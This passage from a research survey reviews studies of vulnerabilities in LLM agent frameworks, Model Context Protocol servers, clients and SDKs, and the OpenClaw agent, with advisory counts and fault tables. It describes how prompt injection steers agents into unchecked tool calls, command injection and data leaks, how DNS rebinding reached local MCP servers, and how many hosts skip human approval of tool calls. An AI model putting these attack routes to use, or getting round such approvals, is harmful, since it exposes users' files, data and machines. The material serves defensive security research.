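| Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training or search data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical form of text used for searching | 1 |

The top category, "supply chain", is not very informative. Every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other software can depend on, so a labeller could justify applying the label to most of them. Shifat and colleagues found it alongside 37 different CWEs.

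Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label, and 7 had prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency together. In these seven, an attacker's text influences the model's request to a tool, the program passes on the request without checking it properly, and the tool has enough power to do damage. In GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, for example, the request reached a component that could execute commands. A developer can interrupt this sequence by checking the request or reducing the tool's permissions, even if the attacker's text still influences the model.

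CWE labels don't show whether an attack runs through a model. Among the 20 advisories with excessive agency, the label for command injection appears 8 times, and a closely related label for operating system commands appears 5 times. Both labels are correct, because outside text does end up running as a command, but a vulnerability in a web form with no model behind it can have the same labels. Sorting advisories by CWE alone therefore groups the two kinds of attack together.

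Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to text-processing software. Its advisory is correctly labelled as code injection, but attackers reach the vulnerability through prompt templates and model-generated text.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The findings "37 per cent agent-specific" and "no new weaknesses" are compatible. Shen and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake either, since all 14 of their types also occur in software that doesn't use a language model. Their 37 per cent is the share of vulnerabilities in which the route to the mistake goes through the parts that make a program an agent. For example, the flaw in the LlamaIndex database feature is SQL injection when classified by type of mistake and agent-specific when classified by route.

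Shifat and colleagues' OWASP labels allow a fairer comparison. Their published overlaps imply that 20 of the 100 advisories involve prompt injection or improper output handling, or 29 if excessive agency is included. That is close to the other study's stricter figure of 29 per cent.

The match is partly coincidental. Shifat and colleagues' packages include vLLM and Ollama, which run models but don't necessarily let them call tools. Including these packages should lower the share of attacks that go through a model. Only Shen and colleagues also used public issues. Still, in both sets of records, the model seems to be part of the attack in between a fifth and a third of cases.

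A developer who knows about SQL injection will therefore recognise the fault in the LlamaIndex feature, and existing code-scanning tools may find the line that runs the command, but the developer can't fix the fault in the usual way. Shen and colleagues also point out that the fault is harder to test for, because an attacker can phrase a request in countless ways and the same request may produce different output each time.

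### 529 vulnerabilities across the supply chain

The CWE list has a category, CWE-1426, for programs that fail to check a model's output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this category in *SoK*, a larger study of the software for building and running language models. The study examined 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects, which ranged from training software to chat interfaces. Only 33 of the vulnerabilities (6 per cent) were in orchestration frameworks, the group that includes LangChain.

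The researchers sorted the causes into four main classes:

- Improper control of a resource, such as a file or network connection, caused 242 vulnerabilities (46 per cent). Path traversal alone accounts for 130.
- Improper neutralisation, which means letting untrusted text act as code or commands, caused 133 (25 per cent).
- Improper access control caused 65 (12 per cent).
- Errors in calculation or in handling unexpected conditions caused 14 (3 per cent).

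The other 75 had rarer causes. These totals differ slightly from the paper's breakdown by CWE, which adds up to 226 for the first class and 76 for the third, but the order of the classes is the same either way.

Wang and colleagues place 28 vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, about a fifth of those in the second class. In their examples, unchecked model output leads to an altered database query, code execution or a script in a user's browser. Labellers will choose CWE-1426 if they classify these cases by the source of the text, and an ordinary injection category if they classify them by its effect. Whether the statistics show a new kind of weakness, which Shifat and colleagues did not find, therefore depends partly on how the cases are labelled.

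The sample is also heavily skewed toward one source and a few projects. Of the 597 candidate records, 397 came from huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. Four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) accounted for 178 of the final 529 vulnerabilities, and none is primarily an agent framework. The high share of path traversal is good evidence about the wider supply chain, but it isn't a reliable guide to what LangChain or CrewAI users should worry about most.

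### Applications and the software that runs models

*Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) separates applications from their underlying software. Its "local inference frameworks" are programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM that run a model on the user's own hardware. These differ from agent frameworks, though an agent may use one to generate the model's replies.

The study searched for GitHub advisories published up to June 2025 for 89 popular applications and three inference frameworks, and found 50. The inference frameworks had 29, and the other 21 came from just ten of the applications. Some of the remaining 79 applications probably had vulnerabilities too, but their maintainers may not use GitHub's advisory system.

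In applications, the most common vulnerabilities were server-side request forgery (6 advisories) and stored cross-site scripting (5), where an attacker's script is saved on the server and served to later visitors. In inference frameworks, they were denial of service (10) and remote code execution (7). All the labels for memory errors and unsafe deserialisation were also in inference frameworks. That helps explain why deserialisation has 22 labels in Shifat and colleagues' data, which includes the inference framework vLLM, but accounts for only 3 of the 221 vulnerabilities in popular agent projects.

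Gomez-Rangel and colleagues conclude that software built on language models does not introduce entirely new classes of vulnerability. But 15 of the 29 inference advisories had no CWE, and the researchers also argue that some of these do not fit the existing categories. Their examples include attacks on prefix caching, which saves work by reusing the processing of text that several prompts share. These attacks can leak information through small differences in response time.

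However, a missing CWE label is weak evidence that a vulnerability belongs to a new class. The researchers say that some of the 15 are memory or deserialisation errors that could have had a standard CWE. The kinds of input that must be treated as untrusted are more convincingly new. Several flaws let a malicious model file crash the program or run code when loaded, and few developers outside machine learning have to treat such files as a threat.

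Under the paper's own definition, a vulnerability is "LLM-specific" if its consequences affect the model's functioning or expose data connected with the model. Only three of the 21 application advisories described such a vulnerability. One vulnerability leaked an access token for a local model server, another exposed users' chats, and the third leaked a key for a model service. All three resulted from ordinary access-control failures.

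Shen and colleagues would not call such flaws agent-specific, because an attacker can exploit them without going through the model. Deleting a company's sales records through the LlamaIndex feature is agent-specific under their definition, but probably not LLM-specific under Gomez-Rangel and colleagues', because it damages an ordinary database. A percentage of "AI-specific" vulnerabilities therefore means little without the definition used.

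### Eleven flaws in six frameworks

In the 52 cases of unchecked model output, the damage happens in a tool. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal, of the security company Check Point, instead looked for flaws in the frameworks' own code. On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, they presented 11 vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Their briefing's title begins "No Tools Required", according to Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*. An attacker who gets text into an agent may not need a dangerous tool if the framework mishandles that text.

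Check Point's own write-up describes three of the flaws, all in LangGraph. LangGraph can save an agent's state as a checkpoint so the agent can resume later. Two of the flaws let user input alter queries to the databases that store these checkpoints, and the third was unsafe deserialisation when a checkpoint was loaded. The attack that combines them works only on self-hosted servers that use certain storage options and let users control search filters. LangChain's managed service was not affected, and newer versions fix all three flaws.

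*Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) gives second-hand details of the other frameworks. It reports that the most severe flaw was in Microsoft Agent Framework, which was not yet generally available. This flaw was also unsafe deserialisation of checkpoints, so content planted by one user could run as code when another user went back to an earlier point in a session. In Google's kit, a built-in development assistant that could execute code did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could use it.

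Callahan reports that neither the Microsoft flaw nor the Google flaw received a CVE number. A study that relies on CVE records would miss both, including the one Callahan ranks worst of the 11.

Most of these flaws are conventional. Callahan's list of types includes deserialisation, server-side request forgery and path traversal. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), citing The Register, reports that Tal said most did not belong to a new class of AI vulnerability. Developers can fix the LangGraph query flaws without removing anything users need, so these flaws are more like LlamaIndex's search flaw than its text-to-SQL feature.

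Check Point argues that such flaws are more dangerous in an agent framework because of what the agent can reach. A LangGraph server may hold customer records, past conversations and keys for model services. The argument is reasonable, although an ordinary business application can hold much of the same data. The 11 flaws also don't show which framework is safest, because the number found in each depends on where the two researchers looked.

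Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts more of the blame on application developers. The team built the same application twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen, and tried nine attack scenarios on both. Most of the attacks did not depend on the framework. The team attributes them to insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe connections to tools.

Both findings can be true, because Unit 42 tested what happens when a developer builds an insecure application, while Check Point searched for faults that a careful developer could inherit. The same attack succeeded in both versions, which suggests that moving a badly designed application from CrewAI to AutoGen would do little to make it safer. The frameworks may still be partly responsible, since both could have the same unsafe defaults.

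## What goes wrong in software built on the Model Context Protocol?

An MCP tool call passes through at least three pieces of software: the host, the server, and whatever program or service the server controls. Most faults that developers report arise where these pieces meet. Published vulnerabilities are mainly in servers that pass a tool's arguments to a sensitive operation without checking them, but an unsafe default in an SDK can affect many more users.

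### Two catalogues of faults

In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied servers written in Python. They searched GitHub for code that uses the official Python SDK and found 13,555 repositories. After dropping unpopular projects, tutorials and others that did not fit, they had 279, with 8,304 closed issues in English. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the bug reports and discard stale and duplicate ones, which left 3,282. They then grouped these by topic and kept the groups that concerned MCP itself, plus any other report whose summary mentioned it. That gave them 407 issues to label by hand.

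Only about one bug report in eight had much to do with MCP. The rest concerned user interfaces, databases and other ordinary parts of the software. The proportion is approximate because GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the reports, classified only 77 per cent of a 40-issue test set correctly.

The researchers excluded 24 issues whose cause they could not establish. Some of the remaining issues described several faults, so the table counts labels (419 in total) rather than issues.

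| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 32% | A tool receives arguments in a form it does not accept |
| Between the server and the host | 120 | 29% | The host starts the server with the wrong command or settings |
| The server's own set-up | 115 | 27% | A package that the server needs is missing or has the wrong version |
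| Documentation | 29 | 7% | The instructions are wrong or incomplete |
| General programming | 22 | 5% | A typing mistake crashes the program |

Taraghi and colleagues had already removed most ordinary bugs when they selected issues about MCP. Their 5 per cent for general programming therefore doesn't show that MCP servers are better programmed than agent frameworks, where Zhang and colleagues found 52 per cent.

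Few of these faults are clearly safety-relevant. In two cases, information from one user session leaked into another. In five, a tool recorded an operation as successful when it did not have the intended effect. Another 11 involved permissions, a category that includes both tools that acted outside their permitted scope and tools that could not do their legitimate work.

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied only faults that appear while a server is running. They took 473 active projects, in any programming language, from two public catalogues of MCP servers and chose the 200 with the most bug reports and fixes. They used keyword searches to narrow the projects' discussions to 2,016, then read these and confirmed 833 runtime faults. Two people labelled every case, and their agreement in the final round had a kappa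 of 0.94.

They sorted the faults into 11 categories. The largest are tools (192 faults, or 23 per cent), data formats (147, or 18 per cent), and state and configuration (143, or 17 per cent). They had discarded 489 discussions about building the software or setting up its environment, problems that Taraghi and colleagues counted under server set-up. This difference alone makes the two sets of percentages hard to compare.

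Some of the published examples also raise doubts about the labelling. The study uses the same issue from Amazon's collection of MCP servers to illustrate missing limits on request volume, an unavailable model provider and missing login details. Another example comes from LangGraph's JavaScript version, although the study was meant to exclude agent frameworks. The categories are a useful list of things that go wrong, but the counts deserve less trust than the kappa suggests.

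### What developers say they have met

Both teams then surveyed developers. Taraghi and colleagues collected email addresses for 10,756 contributors, also advertised in online forums, and received 41 valid responses. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 people and received 55. Because so few people replied, those who had struggled with MCP may be over-represented.

Still, 67 per cent of respondents in each survey had met faults in handling a tool's output, while such faults make up only 18 of Taraghi and colleagues' 419 labels from issue trackers, or 4 per cent. Perhaps developers work around these faults without reporting them, or describe the symptom too vaguely for anyone to trace it to the tool's output.

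The severity ratings are weaker evidence. Respondents to Taraghi and colleagues' survey gave the highest severity score to mismatches between how the host and the server expect to communicate. The published percentages imply that 13 of 30 respondents had encountered this fault but at least 18 rated it, so at least five rated a problem they had never had.

Owotogbe and colleagues report that their respondents had met 20 of the 27 fault types on average, but their results table gives about 12. The figure of 20 probably refers to the 45 items in the survey, which the researchers later merged into 27 types. On average, 44 per cent of respondents answered "yes" to each item, and 44 per cent of 45 is 20. Authorisation faults, which 40 per cent of respondents had met, were among those they took most seriously, with 73 per cent of the ratings "major" or "critical".

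### How a valid reply can hide a failure

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a standard format for asking another program to do something. A request contains an identifier and the name of an operation. The reply contains either a result or an error. It also repeats the identifier so the client can match the reply to the request.

MCP adds rules to JSON-RPC about what a reply means, so a server can follow JSON-RPC and still violate MCP. If a tool runs but fails, the server should return a result marked as an error to inform the model of the failure. If a tool declares an output format, its result must match that format.

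Suppose an agent asks a server to save a file and the disk is full. A badly written server might catch the error, discard it and return an ordinary result. The reply has the correct identifier and all the required fields, so the host accepts it, and the model tells the user that the file was saved.

Owotogbe and colleagues describe a bug in Basic Memory, a server that stores notes for agents. When a request contained a path with underscores, the server returned an empty result even though matching notes existed, because it stored the paths in a different form. An empty list is a valid search result, so nothing in the response indicated a fault to the host or the model. A server for Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in notebooks, returned source code with every character on its own line, but the response was still valid under the message format.

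The researchers compare these cases to "gray failure" in large computer systems, where a component appears healthy but performs poorly. They say many of the 833 faults produced valid-looking replies but don't give a total. In the previous studies of agents, silent errors often began with something the model wrote. Here the model receives false information, so even a very capable one will be misled unless it checks the outcome another way, such as by reading the file back.

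Configuration faults can also be silent. In Apache APISIX, a gateway that passes requests between programs, an operator had configured one logging component not to record response contents. A second component had the opposite setting, which overrode the first because the two components shared code. APISIX then logged the contents without warning. This bug has little to do with MCP, but it is safety-relevant because it exposes data.

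### Vulnerabilities in servers

Public bug reports contain few exploitable flaws, so Shi, Fu and colleagues searched for such flaws directly. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) combines records from the US National Vulnerability Database with advisories and issues from 100 popular server projects, and reports 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

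| Type | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 51% |
| Path traversal | 9 | 17% |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | 11% |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 8% |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 6% |
| Code injection | 2 | 4% |
| SQL injection | 2 | 4% |

Taint-style vulnerabilities make up 43 of the 53, or 81 per cent. The rest are unauthorised access and DNS rebinding (explained below). Command injection is far more prominent here than in Shen and colleagues' sample of agent projects, where it accounted for 7 of 221 vulnerabilities and code injection for 48. A likely reason is that many MCP servers are thin wrappers around existing command-line programs such as Git, and build their commands from the tool's arguments.

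An attacker triggers 40 of the 53 vulnerabilities (75 per cent) when the agent calls a tool. The other 13 arise during registration, when the server presents its tools to the client. Tool calls are riskier because the model fills in the arguments, which prompt injection may influence.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2025-5276 in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages and other files to Markdown. Its web page tool checked only that the request contained an address, so an attacker who could influence the agent could make the server fetch pages from a private network. In response, the developers restricted the kinds of address the tool accepts.

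Tool descriptions do little to help the model recognise such requests. Of the 1,856 tools examined, only 7 per cent had descriptions that mentioned any security restriction. The researchers then wrote a program that adds warnings to the descriptions and asks the model to reconsider each call, and tested it with GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts.

Without protection, 57 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Warnings matched to the tool's risks reduced this to 7 per cent, having the model reconsider the call reduced it to 2 per cent, and combining the two reduced it to 0.04 per cent. Even a warning about the wrong type of vulnerability reduced the rate to 10 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model more cautious in general. The researchers measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how many legitimate calls a cautious model would refuse.

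This defence also leaves the faulty code in place. As He and colleagues point out, attackers can exploit many server flaws without involving a model. Anyone who can connect to the server directly can send it the same arguments.

### Do clients and SDKs have different flaws?

Of the 24 vulnerabilities He and colleagues studied, 11 are in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in SDKs. The table groups the labels the researchers published for each record.

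| Type | Servers | Clients | SDKs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection or other code execution | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access or a built-in password | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DNS rebinding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that server flaws are mostly injection and path traversal, while flaws in clients and SDKs tend to involve access control, passwords and the way programs connect. Their labels only partly support this, because 8 of the 13 vulnerabilities in clients and SDKs are also command injection or code execution. Path traversal is the only type unique to servers, and three of the server records come from one program, mcp-server-git.

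The component labels are also rough. Flowise, a tool for building agents, counts as a server. Orval, which generates code from descriptions of web services, counts as a client, although its flaw was in the part that generates MCP servers. With only 24 records, relabeling two or three would noticeably change the breakdown by component.

Servers and clients differ more clearly in where dangerous input comes from. It can reach a server through the arguments it receives, and a client through the servers it connects to or through links and files from elsewhere. Orval, for example, copied text from a service's description into the code it generated without sanitizing it. A malicious description could therefore run code on a developer's computer before anyone had started an agent.

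A flaw in Dive, a desktop host, let a link add or replace an MCP server in the user's settings without a clear enough confirmation prompt. Careful input checking in the user's existing servers would not have prevented this, because the attacker could supply the server.

He et al. attribute 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities to missing or inadequate input checks, 4 to weak access control and 3 to gaps in the protocol. Two vulnerabilities have two of these causes, and one has none. Two of the three protocol gaps affected the official TypeScript SDK. One was a text-matching pattern that could take so long on certain inputs that the server stopped responding. The other was a lack of protection against DNS rebinding.

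### DNS rebinding and the TypeScript SDK

Browsers try to stop a page on one website from reading another site's data. They tell sites apart by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates each name into a network address. In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the address for their own site's name to that of the visitor's computer. Because the name is still the same, the browser lets the attacker's page communicate with programs running there.

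Web requests usually include a "Host" header, with the name the browser meant to contact, and an "Origin" header, with the site whose page made the request. A server meant for local use should protect itself by refusing requests with an unfamiliar name in either header.

Before version 1.24.0, developers had to switch on this protection in the TypeScript SDK. Without it, a malicious website could use the tools of an MCP server on the visitor's machine, according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (*CVE-2025-66414*, 2025). The flaw affected servers that communicated over HTTP and did not require a login. Servers that communicated with the host through standard input and output were not at risk.

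NVD's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) classifies the flaw as an insecure default, which explains why so many projects could share it. A developer who followed the normal steps and wrote no faulty code still ended up with an unprotected server.

Version 1.24.0 turns the protection on for servers that developers create with one helper function and run on their own machine. Developers who assemble the web server themselves still have to add the check after upgrading, as GitLab notes.

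### Was the specification at fault?

According to He and colleagues, the flaw stems from the first MCP specification, which described message formats but left several protections for connections undefined. Each project then made its own choice, and many made the same unsafe one. They recommend adding protection against DNS rebinding to the specification.

For this flaw, however, the 18 June version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required servers to check the Origin header to prevent DNS rebinding. The TypeScript advisory came out on 2 December, more than five months later. The early specification may have shaped the SDK's design, but by then the SDK's default did not meet a written requirement.

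Advisories similar to the TypeScript SDK's exist for the SDKs in Python (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* and Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f*), Go (Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6*), Rust (Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*), Java (Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*) and Ruby (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*).

| SDK | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Protection off by default | On for local servers built with a helper function, from 1.24.0 |
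| Python | Protection off by default | On for servers built with the FastMCP component |
| Go | Protection off by default | On by default for the standard HTTP components |
| Rust | HTTP servers vulnerable in every release before 1.4.0 | Only local host names accepted by default, from April 2026 |
| Java | No check of the Origin header | Repaired in 1.0.0 |
| Ruby | No check of the Host or Origin header | Repaired in 0.23.0 |

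The Java advisory calls the missing check a violation of the specification. The wording of the rule may have contributed to six SDKs sharing the weakness, though this is an inference. The rule applies to "servers", and a server combines the SDK's code with the developer's. The SDK's maintainers could leave the check to developers, while developers assumed that the SDK handled it. Accepting every request is also the easiest setting for someone trying out a server on a laptop.

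A requirement for servers therefore has little effect unless the SDKs apply it by default. Counting each advisory separately also gives six vulnerabilities here, although they are all the same mistake, made by several teams.

### Who has to ask the user?

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub. They observe that the Model Context Protocol does not prescribe how, or whether, an application should get a person's approval before it runs a tool.

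Developers have made very different choices about how to monitor and control tool use. About 91 per cent of the applications log at least some tool activity, and 77 per cent let users enable or disable servers or tools. Only 37 per cent require a person to approve a tool call before it runs. NextChat, for instance, sends the model's request straight to the tool and records it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must accept or cancel.

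A language model did most of the classification, so the exact percentages may be off. In the 63 per cent of applications without approvals, nobody can check a tool's arguments before it runs, so there is one safeguard fewer against a command injection flaw in a server. A log helps only after the tool has run. An application without approvals isn't necessarily defective, though, since it may connect only to harmless tools.

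### What have later versions changed?

The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), made the Origin rule more precise by requiring servers to refuse an invalid Origin with a standard "forbidden" response. According to its list of changes, the revision also set up tiers for SDKs, with requirements for features and maintenance. The tiers could help where SDKs don't apply the specification's rules, provided that the requirements include secure defaults.

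A much larger revision followed on 28 July 2026. It keeps the Origin rule (Model Context Protocol, 2026) but removes the opening exchange between client and server and the sessions that followed it. Each request now carries the information the server needs to interpret it. The revision also changes replies, logins and how servers ask users for information (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Removing sessions should eliminate some of the faults in Owotogbe and colleagues' catalogue, such as requests that arrive before the opening exchange has finished. In their survey, 36 per cent of developers had encountered faults in that exchange, and the same share had encountered faults in session identifiers. A server that keeps state between calls now issues a reference, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The server must check that the reference belongs to the caller, or one user's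 data could still reach another.

Servers must now mark every reply as either complete or needing more input. This will not expose the false successes described earlier, because a server that fails to save a file without detecting the failure will mark its reply as complete.

Letting servers request more input may do more for safety. A server can pause a call and have the client ask the user a question, without keeping a connection open. In the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a manager at the database company Supabase says its tools will be able to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data. This works only if the server asks, so it doesn't replace approval by the host.

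The login rules are also stricter. A client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server, the service that grants access, with another. If a reply includes the name of the authorisation server that issued it, the client must check that name before continuing. These rules are meant to stop clients from confusing one authorisation server with another, and don't help with an MCP server that skips permission checks.

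The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release, and the Rust SDK had a trial version. The Python SDK's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*, describes Host and Origin checks that all the SDK's HTTP connections share and a default request size limit of 4 mebibytes (about 4.2 million bytes).

Most of the vulnerabilities in both datasets begin with the content of tool arguments, and the July revision adds no general rule for checking it. The revision does let developers describe permitted arguments in more detail. A description can require a file path to be text of a certain form, but the server still has to check whether the path lies inside the folder the user meant to share, because that depends on the machine.

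## What do the hundreds of advisories against OpenClaw show?

Most studies of agent vulnerabilities pool a few records from each of many projects. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, has enough advisories to be studied on its own. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub had reviewed 629 of them for its central database by 23 September 2026, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, a long-established machine learning library, was second with 421.

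These records are good evidence that a few design mistakes can produce a very large number of advisories. They are much weaker evidence that OpenClaw is more dangerous than other agents, because few projects have had so many people looking for flaws.

### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, it was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. Within four days of the second renaming it had gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, and by 3 March it was the most-starred software project on the site. In those first weeks it had no security response team and did not require add-ons to be reviewed before publication.

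*A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the route a request takes through OpenClaw. Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking for a list of large files. A channel adapter, the component that connects OpenClaw to one messaging service, receives the message and checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. It then passes the message to the gateway, a central program that authenticates connections and routes traffic between the other parts.

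Next, the agent runtime builds the model's context from the message, the earlier conversation and any installed skills. Skills are add-ons that consist mostly of written instructions. Owners can download them from ClawHub, a public registry, and OpenClaw trusts the instructions as though the owner had written them.

When the model proposes a command, the gateway forwards it to a program on the owner's machine. That program checks the command against a set of rules and any approvals the owner has already given. A permitted command runs either in a sandbox built with Docker, a tool for isolating programs, or directly on the machine with full access to its files.

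### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues first analysed 190 advisories, filed between 31 January and 25 February 2026. They attribute the first 73 to a coordinated audit that ended on 16 February. Another 117 arrived in the eight days from 18 February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group. The April version of the study covers 470 advisories filed up to 15 April and divides them into three waves.

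The later edition counts 223 advisories before the end of February, 33 more than the earlier edition, most likely because the earlier count stopped on 25 February. An additional 33 in the last three days of the month would be 11 a day, a little below the second wave's rate of about 15 a day.

| Component | First 190 | Share of first 190 | Share of all 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
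| Message channels | 35 | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command rules | 46 | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Model context | 5 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 64 | 33.7% | 30.3% |

In February the command rules had the most advisories, and the researchers called them the dominant weak point. Seven weeks later the rules ranked third. Judging by the percentages, they had gained about 31 advisories in that time, while the message channels had gained about 84. The maintainers may have repaired the rules well, or the people searching for flaws may have moved on to the channels. We can't tell which from the shares, so they are a poor guide to where the next flaws will be.

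Only about 11 of the 470 advisories involve the model's context. They concern code that let outside text, such as a Slack channel's description, into the context without marking it as untrusted. In one case, OpenClaw stored a message from another agent session as if the user had typed it. The maintainers added a label that records the source of each such message. Cases where only the model was at fault rarely lead to an advisory.

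### One mistake, thirteen advisories

The message channels are the clearest example of how the number of advisories grew. Thirteen of the first 35 channel advisories came from the same mistake, in adapters for Telegram, Discord, Nextcloud Talk and other services. The adapters recognised permitted senders by display names or usernames, which can change, instead of by permanent account identifiers.

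The Telegram adapter even had an automated test to confirm that it accepted people by username. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to confirm that the adapter rejects them. To avoid locking out people whom owners had already listed by username, they also supplied a tool that looks up each name and replaces it with the account number.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to OpenClaw's use of a separate trust check at each place in the code that needs one. The adapters' developers worked separately and had no shared code for identifying senders or for verifying that a message came from the messaging service. The researchers argue that one shared, audited function for identifying senders would have prevented the flaws in all 13 advisories about sender identification. Ten more channel advisories concern verifying that messages came from the service.

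That is plausible, but a shared function can contain a mistake too. If every adapter had relied on one function with this flaw, OpenClaw would have had one advisory instead of 13. Its owners would have been just as exposed, although one repair would have protected them all. The number of advisories therefore depends partly on how developers organise the code. Similarly, the six SDK advisories for DNS rebinding in the previous section covered the same kind of flaw repeated, but by teams working on separate projects.

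The command rules rest on a different assumption, that a program can tell what a command will do by reading its text. The shell, the program that carries out the command, may interpret the text differently. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three such flaws in separate changes. The researchers doubt that longer lists of forbidden forms will be enough. They recommend that OpenClaw work out how the shell will read a command before allowing it, or run permitted programs without a shell.

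OpenClaw passed sandbox settings to Docker without checking whether they weakened the isolation, because its developers wrongly assumed that all settings came from a trustworthy source. Fixing this took far more work than fixing the adapters, where developers mostly had to delete code. The sandbox fix added 691 lines and removed 6.

Flaws can also be more serious in combination when checks are separate. Three of the advisories describe flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker run code on the owner's machine, because no single check covered the whole path from the model's request to the command. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore want OpenClaw to check, at one common boundary, who is requesting an action and whether they are allowed to do so.

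The evidence is strongest for the channels, where the same error appears repeatedly. For the other components, it comes from a close examination of a handful of repairs. The discussion of causes still uses the February counts, so it doesn't establish that the 280 later advisories have the same causes.

A later audit supports them, though. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the maintainers' announcement, reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws using AI tools and human reviewers. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Recurring problems included permissions that got lost when a request passed through several steps, and checks on one resource followed by an action on another. OpenClaw had already received hundreds of individual repairs by the time of the audit. The maintainers fixed the actionable findings in versions 2026.8.1 and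 2026.7.33.

### What does the code behind the advisories add?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the larger dataset for *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, with all 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May. They wanted to know whether automatic scanners could have found the flaws, so they needed the code from just before each repair. They excluded 130 advisories because they could not recover the repair commit, and another 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. That left 446, or 74 per cent.

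Of the OpenClaw advisories, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common CWE label, with 77 advisories, was incorrect authorisation, where a program checks permission but does so incorrectly. Four closely related labels bring the total for access control to 136, or 30 per cent. Path traversal accounted for 31 advisories and command injection for 30.

Command injection made up half of the vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues found in MCP servers, compared with 7 per cent for OpenClaw. Unlike a typical MCP server, OpenClaw has to control who can give it commands through more than a dozen messaging services.

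The researchers wrote scanning rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them on the 217 published later. They used two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep detected 22 per cent of the later flaws with its standard rules and 67 per cent with the new rules added. CodeQL's rate rose from 14 to 75 per cent. The rates with the new rules were within four percentage points of those for the earlier advisories, so the later flaws seem to have resembled the earlier ones.

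The test was generous, however. A scanner got credit if it raised any warning in any file that the repair had changed, even if the warning had nothing to do with the flaw. When the researchers ran the enlarged rule sets on OpenClaw's current code, each produced more than 3,400 warnings. They checked 50 and judged that 6 matched the problem named in the rule, so some of the successes in the main test were probably due to chance.

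The rules did worst on flaws where the code looked normal but did not show what the developer intended. For example, a list of forbidden addresses that lacks one entry looks just like a complete list. Even the new rules detected at most half of these flaws.

### What do issues and users report?

Advisories leave out most of what users complain about. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on OpenClaw's public issue tracker and Reddit. The researchers collected 358 issues with a security label and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. They also gathered more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 candidates from these posts, and human reviewers kept 162.

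The filter may have missed some relevant posts, although the researchers found none when they read 200 of the posts it rejected. If 1.5 per cent of the rejected posts were relevant, a random sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. A rate that high is unlikely, but it would mean about 350 missed posts, twice as many as the study kept. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

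They then gave each report one or more CWE labels, 521 in all.

| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% |
| Passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

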